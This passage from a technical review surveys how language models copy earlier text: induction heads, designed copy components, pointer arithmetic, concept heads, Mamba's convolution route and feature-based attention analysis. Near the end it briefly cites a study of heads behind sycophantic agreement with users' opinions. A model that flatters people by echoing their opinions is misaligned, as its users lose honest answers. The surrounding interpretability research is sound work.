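Instead of encouraging a model to develop induction heads, designers can build copying into its output. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that points to an earlier position in the text and proposes the token found there. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, as an attention head does, but turns the resulting weights directly into probabilities for the tokens at those positions. The model then blends these with its ordinary predictions:

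probability of a token = (1 − λ) × ordinary probability + λ × copying probability

The model sets a new value of λ, between 0 and 1, at every position. Suppose it sets λ to 0.8 after the second "zib". If the copying component gives "lor" a probability of 0.95 and the ordinary output gives it 0.01, the final probability is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.76. The model learns when to copy through the usual next-token training alone.

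Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the component and tested the largest ones on random sequences repeated once. In sequences 128 tokens long, the models with the component had 4 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Yet the models with the component copied better. If at least some of their layers could attend to the whole text, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048 tokens, a comparable ordinary model had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would have had by giving every token equal probability.

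The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies, at least when comparing models with different designs. But the result doesn't show that a model can copy well without induction, because the new component performs the same function as an induction head. It finds the token that followed an earlier match and raises its probability, just outside the layers where researchers count heads. It probably also depends on an ordinary attention head, because the key at "lor" has to reflect somehow that "zib" came before.

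After further training on instructions and worked answers, the models with the component also scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests than those without it. Godey and Artzi found evidence that this gain came from a better training signal rather than better copying. In an ordinary model, the training signal has to pass from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens through a much narrower output layer, which loses most of it. The copying component gives the signal a second route into the network. When they blocked that route but left the component in place, most of the benefit disappeared. The component also brought no gain in models that read text one byte at a time. Those models have only 257 possible outputs, so they don't have the bottleneck, although their text repeats itself just as much.

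## 2022 to 2026: models that solve the same task by another route

Godey and Artzi built a second way of copying into their models, but training can also produce alternatives that nobody designed. Some end in a head that has the usual induction pattern but receives different information. In others, a head shows the pattern without matching tokens, or the model copies without the pattern.

### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

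In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a Q-composition circuit that they call "pointer arithmetic". An earlier head passes on the position of the first "zib", and the induction head moves forward one position to find "lor".

Moving one step on is harder than adding 1, because a transformer represents each position as a vector. One matrix has to turn the vector for position 1 into a match for position 2, the vector for 57 into a match for 58, and so on. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* explains why this is possible. Position vectors often have a wave-like structure, in which pairs of entries act like clock hands, each turning by a fixed angle per position. If a hand turns 10 degrees per position, a 10-degree rotation always leads to the next position, and a matrix can perform that rotation.

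The circuit also needs position information in the residual stream, where a head's value matrix can read it. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained used positions only to compute queries and keys, so an earlier head had no position to copy. Llama and Pythia handle positions similarly. A model might still compute positions and write them into the residual stream, but the walkthrough's author knew of no case where this had led to induction.

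GPT-2 has suitable earlier heads. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three heads in the first layer of the smallest model that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. In one of them, attention to those copies decays exponentially with distance. Their presence doesn't show that the induction heads use them, and Olsson and colleagues mention their own evidence only briefly.

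Someone who searched GPT-2 for the induction pattern would find the last head in the circuit but could easily assume the wrong wiring, especially if the model also contained a previous-token head. Patching can distinguish the two mechanisms because, before the induction head runs, the crucial information is at "lor" in the standard circuit and at the second "zib" in pointer arithmetic.

### A head that only counts positions

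A head can also reach the right token without matching anything. Suppose a head always attends three positions back. The test sequence is "zib lor fen dax", written twice, either with nothing between the copies or with one extra token, "mup":

| Current token in the second copy | Token that followed it earlier | Head attends to (no gap) | Head attends to (one extra token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zib | lor | lor | fen |
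| lor | fen | fen | dax |
| fen | dax | dax | mup |

The head has a perfect prefix-matching score of 1 when the second copy of the sequence immediately follows the first, but a score of 0 when one extra token separates them. A head that matched tokens would score the same in both cases. A test can't distinguish these two kinds of head if it always repeats sequences of the same length with no gap. Researchers can fix this by varying the length or the gap.

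In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) calculated how accurate a rule that always copies the token a fixed distance back would be on their own task. Each text contained a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, and the model had to predict the tokens in the second copy. When every sequence had the same length, the rule scored 1.000. When the length varied randomly between 24 and 48 tokens, the best fixed distance scored 0.065, compared with 0.0078 for guessing among the 128 possible tokens.

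These figures are for the rule, not for trained heads. The rule still beats guessing because its distance is right for one of the 25 possible lengths, and because longer sequences contribute more predictions to the average. Since the rule scores perfectly when the length is fixed, a model trained on a fixed length could solve the whole task by counting. Maitra and colleagues therefore varied the length in training, and even then didn't rely on attention patterns to identify the circuit.

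Instead, they tested which layer performed induction. Their architecture can blend each query and key with the one at the previous position, much like the smeared keys of 2022, so a single layer can perform induction. They trained models with 2 to 16 layers, so every model also had enough layers for the two-head circuit. When the blend was reasonably strong, switching it off in the first layer alone lowered accuracy by 80 to 88 percentage points, compared with about 2 points at most for the last layer.

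These models did most of the matching in the first layer, even though they had more layers. Models with no blend, and some deeper ones with a weak blend, showed signs of the two-layer route. A small change in architecture can therefore change which circuit training produces. Maitra and colleagues warn that switching off the blend in the first layer also alters the input to every later layer, so this test shows where the model needs the blend but doesn't fully identify the circuit.

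### How varied training data favour matching

Training data can also affect whether a model solves a task by matching tokens or by counting them. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. Each training text had as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger.

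With three fillers before the first trigger and three after the answer, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. When the two groups of fillers are equal, the answer is always halfway through the text, (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5 in this case, so a model can find it from the text's length alone. Kawata and colleagues tested for this shortcut with texts that had unequal numbers of fillers. With one filler before the first trigger and five after the answer, the right answer is at position 3, but the halfway rule still gives position 5.

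Under this rule, the distance the head looks back grows with the length of the text instead of staying fixed. The standard test for induction heads uses a random sequence written twice, in which the token to copy is at the halfway point for only one of the scored positions. This head would therefore have a prefix-matching score close to zero and correctly fail the test, while a head that always looks back by the right fixed distance would get a perfect score.

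Kawata and colleagues proved when a one-layer model learns each method. They gave the model the identity of the preceding token as part of every input, so that one layer was enough for induction, and simplified training to one large step for each weight matrix. The result depends on how varied the filler lengths are:

max-sum ratio = largest value of (qₗ ÷ l) ÷ sum of all values of (qₗ ÷ l)

Here *l* is the number of fillers in each place, and *qₗ* is the share of training texts with that number. The ratio is 1 if *l* is always 3, 0.27 if *l* varies evenly from 3 to 8, and 0.20 if *l* varies evenly from 13 to 18.

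The ratio compares the strengths of the two methods. The model learns a separate link between positions for each filler length, such as from 9 to 5 or from 11 to 6. But every text with the same trigger strengthens the same link between the trigger and the token after it. Varied lengths therefore divide the positional signal among many weak links, while the matching signal keeps growing. Below a certain ratio the model learns induction, and above a somewhat higher one it fails on some of the unequal texts. Both thresholds fall roughly in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because the matching signal is divided among the triggers.

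Kawata and colleagues found the same tendency in a three-layer transformer with MLPs, trained in the ordinary way. As the range of filler lengths widened, the model made fewer halfway errors and did better on unequal texts, although the change was less abrupt than in the theory.

Natural text repeats itself at many distances, so heads that only count positions are probably rare in ordinary language models. They are more likely in small models trained on artificial tasks, where the layout can be completely regular. Much of the detailed evidence about induction circuits comes from such models.

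### Copying words instead of tokens

Large language models can copy meaningful text in two ways at once. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

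They found both kinds by activation patching. Take "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but its first half consists of other tokens, so the model has nothing to copy.
3. The researchers save one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean prompt and paste it into the same place in the corrupted prompt.
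4. They measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

A head that copied only the next token would copy "w", which is already in the prompt. If the patch raises the probability of "ax", the head has probably copied information about the whole word, which later layers can use when they process "w". The head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other terms. To find token heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the increase in the next token's probability.

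A head might pass the concept test by copying several tokens ahead, regardless of their meaning. To check this, the team measured how strongly each head promoted the token after next when the tokens were random. The largest effects were at least three times smaller than with real words, which supports the view that the heads carry words rather than arbitrary strings.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different positions. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", while concept heads attend to "ane", the first position where the model has read the whole word. In Llama-2-7b, some concept heads also attended to the next token, but Feucht and colleagues report next-token scores of only up to about 0.20 for them, so a search with the common cut-off of 0.3 would miss them. The standard test uses random tokens,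 which don't form words, so it gives these heads little chance to do what they normally do.

Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. The model had to continue a list of ten words, either by repeating it or by giving a translation, synonym or antonym of each word. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
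|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |
| Repeat English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The bottom row suggests that either kind of head alone is enough to copy English words. Removing both at once would test this more directly. The two kinds were less clearly separated for single-token words, and removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b than in the other models.

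Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b, about 3% of its heads, and asked it to copy a sentence about a writer's comments on a poem. The model kept most of the meaning but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed the order of the rest. Llama-3-8b, also with token heads removed, was asked to copy a short Python loop and instead wrote it as a list comprehension, which is more compact.

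Concept heads can explain these paraphrases. They provide the meaning of what comes next, which can often be worded in several ways, and the heads that identify the earlier tokens have been removed. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot". They removed 32 heads because the effect was easy to see at that number and the model hadn't yet stopped copying altogether, so the examples illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

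Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept heads carry meaning. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. When they patched function vector heads instead, the output kept the Japanese word's meaning but changed language. The two groups overlap, since the top concept head in each Llama model was also the top function vector head.

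In these models, some heads copy from earlier text using the meanings of words instead of individual tokens. A researcher who looked only for prefix matching would miss them. Removing the heads found this way would leave the copying of English words almost intact, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that attention to the earlier text didn't matter.

### Associative recall in different architectures

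The mechanism can change even more in models that aren't transformers. A transformer can attend to every earlier token through its keys and values, while a state space model compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state that it updates at each token, so long texts take less computation to process. Just before each update, Mamba, one of the best-known state space models, also uses a short convolution to mix the current token with the previous three.

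*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures on associative recall. In this task, a model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The main experiment used 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The architectures included ordinary attention, Mamba, and Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute.

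To find out how two-layer models solved the task, Arora and colleagues corrupted the earlier key. In the example, they might replace the first "C" with another letter, so the model could no longer tell which value went with "C". They then restored the original activations at one position, between the two layers, and checked whether the answer came back:

- If restoring the value ("3") works, the first layer has already attached the key to its value. This is what the standard induction circuit does.
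- If restoring the query (the final "C") works, the first layer has already brought the necessary information to the end of the text. The researchers called this direct retrieval.
- If restoring the key (the earlier "C") works, the first layer has not yet moved the information, and the second layer does the retrieval.

The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the widest models:

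| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

Attention and Based recovered completely when the researchers restored the value, so both used induction. Mamba recovered only when they restored the query. DeltaNet, another recurrent design, did almost as well as Mamba and followed the same pattern. The other three architectures did poorly or failed.

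But direct retrieval includes more than one mechanism. A transformer that used pointer arithmetic would also recover at the query, because its first layer would have written the position of the earlier "C" there. The attention models in this experiment had position embeddings, so they could perhaps have learned to do this, but the 4.3% in the last column shows that they didn't.

### The step that the first test missed

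At this point, Mamba seemed to solve the task without induction. Its one-layer results supported that conclusion, since one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, above the two-layer version's 91.25%, while one-layer attention failed.

Mamba could not learn the task without its short convolutions, or with a convolution window of only one token. Accuracy jumped when the window grew from one token to two, the smallest window that includes the previous token. Olsson and colleagues had similarly found that smeared keys let one-layer transformers perform induction. Mamba might therefore be connecting keys and values inside a single layer, where a test between layers could not detect the connection.

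Arora and colleagues corrupted the key again, but this time restored only the output of the short convolution, at different positions. Ten of their Mamba models performed well enough to analyse. In nine, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key. In the other, the second layer's convolution moved it to the position of the value, as attention does.

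In "C 3 F 9", the convolution at the next key, "F", can see "C", "3" and "F" together, so it can pass the pair "C 3" to the state. When "C" appears again at the end of the text, the model retrieves "3" from the state. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, which they now defined as associating a key with its value and then retrieving the value when the key appears again. In Mamba, both stages usually take place in one layer and involve different components.

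The two experiments are consistent. The earlier one correctly found that nothing at the value's position, between the layers, carried the association, but the association could still have existed elsewhere.

### When the value isn't next to the key

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, so a short window is enough to connect them. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task, associative treecall, in which related tokens can be further apart. They compare it to reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then completing "The chicken was eaten by" with "John". They generated the texts from an artificial grammar that arranges symbols in a tree, and the model had to link each symbol to its parent.

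Judged by the test between layers, Attention and Based again used induction, and intact Mamba again used direct retrieval. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture at every width. On this task, Mamba could also learn without short convolutions, reaching 93.4% at the largest width. Restoring the value in this version brought back most of its performance, so it had learned a two-layer form of induction like attention's. Mamba can therefore use either route, depending on the task and the components it has.

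How a model solved the task didn't clearly determine how well it performed on new cases. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible query-answer pairs out of training, attention and Mamba both generalised better than most of the other architectures, although they solved the task differently. All the models did worse on the unseen pairs, and for attention at the largest width, accuracy fell from 95.62% to 68.12%.

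These are small models trained on artificial tasks, but there is similar evidence from natural text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. They found induction circuits with a similar structure in both. In Mamba, however, the local convolution often delayed information by one position, so the model wrote a token into its state only at the next token. They call this the "off-by-one" motif. It fits Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba stores a pair one position after the value.

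*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs a longer context than transformers before induction emerges. It measures induction by how similar Mamba's states are at matching positions in a repeated sequence. This is weaker evidence than restoring the answer, because reading the same tokens could make two states similar even if the model doesn't use the match to predict the next token.

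### Good performance with many attention patterns

Transformers with the same architecture can also solve a task with very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this using sets of balanced bracket strings known as Dyck languages. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, so "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not, and the only closing bracket that can follow "[()" is "]".

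An obvious way to match brackets is to attend to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier work had found heads that did so. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend this way. The models' attention patterns varied widely and often had no obvious connection with the structure of the brackets.

The explanation is that a matched pair of brackets should have no effect on what comes next. If someone adds "()" in the middle of a valid string, the right prediction at the end stays the same. The contributions of "(" and ")" must therefore cancel out in the second layer. Wen and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on the attention scores (the numbers before the softmax):

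score of "(" − score of its matching ")" = the same amount for every closing bracket the model may be processing

They considered a simplified model whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under some further conditions, the model can make the best possible predictions for strings of any length only if its scores satisfy this equation. If they do, the model can make those predictions with suitable values and a large enough MLP.

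Many attention patterns meet the condition, including one that attends equally to every token, because all the scores are then equal and the difference is always zero. In "[()", the values of "(" and ")" can cancel, leaving information about "[". The model can use this to predict "]" even though its attention pattern doesn't single out any bracket.

Trained models that came closer to satisfying the condition tended to generalise better, and encouraging it during training helped them handle longer strings. The attention scores therefore contained useful information about the models, but researchers had to know which relationship between the scores to look for.

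Induction probably allows fewer solutions than bracket matching. With few types of bracket and a limited depth, an average over the whole string can hold everything the model needs. For induction, an average over hundreds of random tokens would have to preserve much more, as Sanford and colleagues' theorem about one-layer models shows. Wen and colleagues argue against drawing conclusions from a single head or weight matrix, but they say their results don't contradict efforts to work out the complete circuit of a particular model.

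### How broad should the definition be?

Arora and colleagues defined induction without mentioning attention, so they could say that Mamba performs it. Under the 2022 definition, Mamba can't have induction heads. But if researchers widen the definition each time they find a model that solves the task another way, "induction" may end up meaning only that the model gave the right answer, rather than naming a mechanism.

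This objection is convincing against a definition based only on accuracy. If the test texts always repeat at the same distance, even a rule that counts positions would qualify. The objection is less convincing against the two-stage definition, which excludes that rule because the rule never connects a value with its key.

A strict reading of the two-stage definition also excludes pointer arithmetic, the alternative circuit in GPT-2. That circuit doesn't link "zib" to "lor" until "zib" appears again, when the model computes which earlier position to attend to. The 2022 definition includes this circuit but excludes Mamba, which the two-stage definition includes.

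The choice of definition matters most when researchers want to predict what will happen to a model under new conditions:

| Route | Prefix-matching score | Works if the gap changes? | What should stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-head circuit | High | Yes | Removing the previous-token head |
| Pointer arithmetic | High | Yes | Removing the duplicate-token head |
| Fixed distance | High if the test uses that distance | No | Inserting one token |
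| Concept heads | Usually low | Yes | Replacing the words with random tokens |
| Mamba's short convolution | Not defined | Yes | Shrinking the window to one token |

A researcher who knows that a model matches content instead of counting positions can predict whether it will copy from a text with an unfamiliar layout. A broad definition helps with this prediction because it groups the models that should succeed. But switching the ability off also requires knowing which components supply the match, and a broad definition doesn't identify them.

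A narrow definition has the opposite problem. A comment on *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the usual induction test, which uses random tokens. The researchers found this dependence by replacing the distant part of each head's input with text from elsewhere and measuring how much the model's loss rose. They didn't know whether these heads were doing something like induction on natural text or something unrelated. Calling them induction heads because they use the context would make the term cover much of what attention does, but a low score on random tokens isn't enough to rule them out.

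The most practical solution is to use "induction" to mean finding an earlier match and using what came with it, and to name the route separately. Feucht and colleagues do this by distinguishing "token" from "concept" induction heads, so readers can guess from the names which texts each kind should be able to copy.

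## 2025 and 2026: working parts that the standard score misses

Even in models that copy through ordinary attention heads, the prefix-matching score can miss part of the circuit. It is unlikely to detect looser matching, and it is close to zero for a head that helps with the match but doesn't attend to the token after the match, however important that head is to the model.

### A head that matches rhymes

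In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for browsing what attention heads do across a large sample of ordinary text. They tried it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and looked for induction heads with a version of the prefix-matching score that uses ordinary text instead of random tokens. Induction heads in the early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely.

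In one text, a looser head did some ordinary induction. For example, at the end of "I'm", it attended to the token that had followed "I'm" earlier. But it attended most strongly from "gleam", a word that had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

This is induction if a rhyme counts as a match. The head predicts a line break after "gleam" because one followed "dream", which rhymes with it. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or items in the same place in two lists.

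The score doesn't count the head's attention there, because "gleam" is not a repeat. A head like this scores high only if it also does enough literal induction.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To find out what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues used a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues introduced in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The method describes the residual stream in terms of features, which are directions picked out by a separately trained tool. Each feature tends to be active when the text has a particular property. The stream at any position is roughly the sum of its active features, each weighted by its strength. The tool used in *HeadVis* has 10 million features.

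The 2021 analysis had split an attention score by the heads that wrote each part of the query and key. The same expansion works for features:

attention score ≈ sum, over all pairs, of (strength of query feature) × (strength of key feature) × (how well the head matches the two)

The last factor comes from the head's QK circuit. Here is an invented example for "gleam" and the line break after "dream":

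| Feature at "gleam" | Feature at the line break | Strengths | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ee" sound at the end of a line | Line break after an "ee" sound | 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| "ee" sound at the end of a line | Line break | 3 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Current token is "gleam" | Line break after an "ee" sound | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Current token is "gleam" | Line break | 2 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

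The total is 6.8, and the pair of sound features contributes 88% of it. In a head that copies literally, the largest term would instead pair "current token is zib" with "this token came after zib". In the real head, the largest term was the pair for the "ee" sound.

Luger and colleagues split the head's output in the same way, and the main term was the one they would expect from literal induction. A feature for a line break at the attended position raised a feature for producing a line break. The head departed from literal induction only in the matching step.

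Olsson and colleagues had suggested that a head could match more abstractly by reading the output of earlier layers. This head apparently does so, since no token's embedding contains the information that the word is at the end of a line.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from separate kinds of information. It finds them by looking for small subspaces of the queries and keys, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's features. The paper applies this method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

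### What feature attribution leaves open

The rhyme result explains why a head attended to a certain place in an example. Luger and colleagues didn't test whether the model ends its lines less reliably without the head, so they didn't measure how much the model depends on this mechanism.

Explaining single examples can also suggest the wrong rule. Another head in the same model links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The method also looks at one pair of positions at a time, whereas softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, so the method can't show whether a head attends to a rhyme only because the text contains no exact match.

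Still, it can explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head that isn't an induction head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that position, and a token-level score would miss them. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

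A harder case is a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. Much like an induction head, it copies from the position it attends to, but it matches features for "content the model has marked as relevant" with features for "about to produce such content". It does something similar in dialogues and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

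The term "induction head" fits the rhyme head better than this one, because what came before the attended token resembles the current token, and the rhyme head predicts that the same thing will follow.

Researchers still use exact repeats to decide which heads are induction heads. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tests heads on a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice. It counts every head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head and none that scores below 0.1, and it uses a bend in the curve of ranked scores to decide the cases in between. This is a reasonable way to find heads that copy literally, but it would exclude a head that matches only by sound or meaning.

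The same limit applies when researchers use a low score to rule out induction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* concludes from the two standard scores that its opinion heads are not induction heads. The scores support this for literal induction, but the heads could still find the user's opinion through a looser match and then copy it.

### Choosing between several earlier continuations

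When a test sequence appears only twice, each token has just one earlier continuation. In ordinary text, a word such as "the" may have dozens, and the standard score doesn't show which of them a head would attend to.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. Within the same layer, one induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A test with only two copies could not distinguish these preferences, because there would be only one earlier copy to attend to.

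When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. The scrambled copy still contained the same tokens, so these heads were evidently using more than the current token.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, used sequences in which the current token alone is never enough to predict the next one. They arranged eight random tokens in four fixed orders, then repeated each order eight times, shuffling the repetitions into one sequence. Suppose two of the orders contain "dax zib lor fen" and "lor zib fen dax". The token after "zib" is "lor" if "dax" came just before "zib", and "fen" if "lor" did.

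Saanum and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They found induction heads with the standard test, then checked where those heads attended in the harder sequences. Of the heads that passed the standard test, some, mostly in later layers, learned over the course of the text to attend to continuations from the matching order. The researchers call these heads adaptive. Others, in earlier layers, spread their attention over right and wrong continuations alike.

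Setting the output of all the induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely reduced the largest model's. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This shows that the models need their induction heads for the task, but the test removed both kinds of induction head at once, so it doesn't show what the adaptive heads contribute on their own.

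The difference also appeared in ordinary sentences. One text mentions San Antonio, home of the Alamo, and San Francisco, home of the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends, "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static one attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 16 such texts, each in two versions with the order of the examples swapped.

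### Where the wider context comes from

An adaptive head needs information about more than one preceding token. To find where this information comes from, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current stretch of text had the same order as the stretch before it. For several heads, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time.

One of these heads, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. After its removal, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost entirely lost its preference for the right ones. In the textbook circuit, removing a previous-token head should stop the induction head from finding any continuation.

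Other heads presumably still supplied the identity of the preceding token, so the removed head must have carried something more. Saanum and colleagues suggest that if a head also passes on what earlier heads have written at the previous token's position, a chain of such heads can move information one position further with each layer. The attention pattern doesn't show this because it always points one step back.

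When the team removed all the heads whose output revealed the order with more than 85% accuracy, the models' predictions got much worse and the induction heads chose the right continuation less often. Removing random heads had a smaller effect. The researchers found similar results in four models from other series, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

### The selectivity screen

The prefix-matching score also misses heads that do other jobs in the circuit. Xu shows this with a test that covers several jobs at once. Each text consists of 256 random tokens and contains a single repeated pair, as in "… zib lor … zib", where the correct next token is "lor".

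For each head, Xu measures the attention from the last "zib" to six kinds of target. These include the token that followed the earlier "zib", the earlier "zib" itself, the token just before the last "zib" and the first token in the text. As before, Xu divides each measurement by what the target would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. The result is the head's selectivity for that target. A head passes the screen for induction if its selectivity for the token after the earlier "zib" is at least 50. This selectivity is the prefix-matching score in different units, so the screen also finds only heads that do the last step of the copying.

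### Early and final circuits

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu applied this screen at successive points in the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but sends each token through only 8 of the 64 alternative MLPs in each layer.

Xu compared the heads that passed the screen when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training:

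overlap = heads in both circuits ÷ heads in either circuit

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. A circuit that starts with five heads and ends with four, two of them original, has an overlap of 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. The overlap varied with the threshold but stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

The same overlap can result from different changes. In OLMo, the overlap is a third because the set grew from one head to three and no head dropped out. In the other two models, strong heads lost the pattern. The two most selective early heads in OLMoE fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another rose from 25 to 165.

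By contrast, heads that became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token, remained sinks, and their number grew as training went on.

Turnover isn't inevitable, at least over short periods. Xu had earlier followed a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as its training switched from one web text dataset to another. The same five heads passed the screen before the switch and after about 0.5 billion more tokens.

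Changing the training data can also shift induction from some heads to others. In Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues found that some heads' induction scores fell substantially while others rose. In the 14-million-parameter model, the scores changed less, and mostly in one direction. Tracking a single head through training can therefore give the wrong idea of what the whole model can do.

### A necessary head that never passes the screen

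A head that loses the induction pattern may still help with induction. To test this, Xu zeroed the output of the heads that lost the pattern, both when the circuit first appeared and at the end of training. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the earlier stage but had no clear effect at the end. In OLMoE, it lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at the earlier stage and 4.0 at the end.

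The difference seems to come from what the heads had become. Pythia's three heads had become attention sinks, while the two strongest in OLMoE had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier "zib" instead of "lor". Removing one of these duplicate-token heads by itself still caused a drop of 3.1 points, compared with 0.3 for an OLMoE head that had become a sink.

The clearest case is L3H15, a head in OLMoE that attended to the earlier occurrence throughout training. Its attention to the token after that occurrence never exceeded the level of evenly spread attention, so it never came near passing the induction screen. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.48 points for random heads in the same layer.

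These effects are large relative to the intact model's accuracy, which was 4.80% for OLMoE, 4.05% for Pythia and 1.00% for OLMo. On 2,000 test texts, OLMoE gave about 96 right answers, and removing L3H15 left about 32. But percentage-point changes are hard to compare between stages of training, because the intact model's accuracy can change too. Pythia must have been right at least 10.2% of the time when its circuit first appeared to have lost that much, so its accuracy on this test later fell.

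The low accuracy probably reflects the test more than the models' ability to copy. With only one repeated pair in 256 random tokens, a model has little evidence that "lor" will come again. When a whole block of 128 random tokens repeats, even the smallest GPT-2 typically assigns the right token a probability of about 80%.

The results are fragile because accuracy starts so close to zero. Removing four random heads from the layers that hold OLMoE's induction circuit lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, more than removing L3H15 did. In a separate check, random removals in those layers often raised accuracy, once to 15.6%, and in Pythia 1B one set of random removals raised it from 4.05% to 36.05%. Xu couldn't find a consistent explanation.

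The comparison for L3H15 is better than these because it uses several random removals in the same layer. Removing L3H15 had an effect 5.6 standard deviations from the average effect of the random removals, but four to eight random removals are too few to convert that figure into a reliable probability.

### What does the duplicate-token head do?

Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier "zib" is a step in the induction circuit. The textbook circuit doesn't include this step, but pointer arithmetic does. However, pointer arithmetic needs position information in the residual stream, and OLMoE, like Llama, doesn't add it there directly.

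Another possibility is that L3H15 gives the induction heads a second source for the current token's identity, as heads that attended to copies of that token did in Redwood's two-layer model. It might also signal that the text has started to repeat, which would make copying more likely to predict the next token correctly. Removing the head can't distinguish these roles, but cutting only its connection to the induction heads' queries would test the first.

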